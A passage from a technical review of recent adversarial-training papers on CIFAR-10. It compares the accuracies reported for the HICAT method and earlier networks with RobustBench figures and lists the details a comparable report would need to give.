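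### How papers from 2025 and 2026 report their data

Recent papers give more detail than the leaderboard does. In their main CIFAR-10 comparison, Huang and colleagues state the architecture, number of generated images and number of epochs for every network. They ran their own method three times and report the variation. They also report that it adds about 4% to training time on CIFAR-10. This detail helps readers judge the result. With one million images, their method does slightly better after 400 epochs than the same training without imitation does after 800, so it saves nearly half the computing.

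Their baselines mostly come from other papers or released networks, and they list a single result for each. This makes small margins, such as their 0.11-point lead over the modified TRADES divergence, less certain.

Wu and colleagues in 2025 and Huang and colleagues in 2026 both used images that Wang and colleagues had released, so differences between their results don't come from a better generator. Other recent work, such as *Robust Alignment* by Wang, Ye and colleagues, avoids differences between generators by training on CIFAR-10 alone.

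A third approach is to retrain every method under one set of rules. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called HICAT. For each training image, HICAT makes an ordinary adversarial example and a version altered to make the network more confident. It estimates how much of that confidence comes from the background, subtracts the part that seems misleading, and trains the network to give the adversarial example a similar answer.

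Luo and colleagues trained all the methods in their main CIFAR-10 comparison for 100 epochs. HICAT came first in each of these settings on a WRN-28-10:

| Additional images | Weight perturbation | Best competing method | HICAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.90% | 53.10% | 54.56% |
| 50,000 generated | 53.29% | 56.92% | 58.11% |
| 500,000 web images | 53.80% | 56.45% | 57.55% |

The consistent lead of 1.1 to 1.5 points is good evidence that HICAT helps under this protocol, but the protocol seems poorly suited to web images. Weight perturbation scores 60.04% on RobustBench with a WRN-28-10 and extra data, 6.2 points more than in this table. Robust self-training reached 59.53% in 2019 with the same network and the same 500,000 images, two points above HICAT. The web images add only 3.0 points to HICAT, compared with about eight in the matched comparisons without CutMix, and they help less than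 50,000 generated images do. Comparing methods under a common protocol is fair, but it doesn't show that a method would still help a well-trained network.

Luo and colleagues also compare HICAT with networks trained on far more data. With 200,000 generated images, a WRN-70-16 reached 62.17%. They list 62.20% for Gowal and colleagues' WRN-70-16, which used 100 million images and 2,000 epochs, so HICAT appears to match it with one five-hundredth of the images. The leaderboard has much higher figures for the earlier networks:

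| Earlier network | Generated images | In Luo and colleagues | AutoAttack on RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, WRN-70-16 | 100 million | 62.20% | 66.11% |
| Gowal and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | 100 million | 61.38% | 63.44% |
| Pang and colleagues (2022), WRN-70-16 | 1 million | 60.20% | 63.35% |
| Pang and colleagues (2022), WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 57.52% | 61.04% |

The clean accuracies in the two sources differ by at most 0.6 points, so the discrepancy is almost entirely in robust accuracy. The leaderboard figures are safer to use because its maintainers run AutoAttack on the trained networks themselves, and the original paper by Gowal and colleagues matches them. By those figures, HICAT is 3.9 points behind on the WRN-70-16 and 2.1 behind on the WRN-28-10. Its 61.32% on the smaller network is still strong for so few images, given that Wang and colleagues reached 59.91%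 with 200,000 generated images and 400 epochs.

Image and epoch counts don't capture all the resources HICAT uses. Each update requires a second search for an altered image, so an epoch takes more computation than in plain adversarial training. HICAT also relies on a ResNet-18 that Luo and colleagues took from RobustBench to separate objects from backgrounds. The ResNet-18 entries there include one trained on 10 million generated images. A method that adds no generated images may still benefit from them indirectly if its helper network was trained on them.

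### What a comparable report would state

For a reader to compare a new result with an old one, both papers would need to give:

- the source and number of the additional images, how they got their labels, and how the researchers removed copies of test images;
- the training data of every other network involved, including generators, labelling classifiers and networks whose features the classifier imitates;
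- the share of CIFAR-10 images in each batch, and the total number of training examples with repeats included;
- the number of parameters, the activation function, and the computing time for both image generation and training;
- the images used to choose the checkpoint;
- the exact attack and its limit, preferably with a second threat model;
- the results of several training runs, and a list of the test images on which each network failed.

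The paper would also need a control network with the same architecture, trained without the additional images. Its training length, augmentation and stopping point should be tuned as carefully as the main network's. A second control, trained on the same additional images with an established method, would separate the effect of a new algorithm from that of its data.
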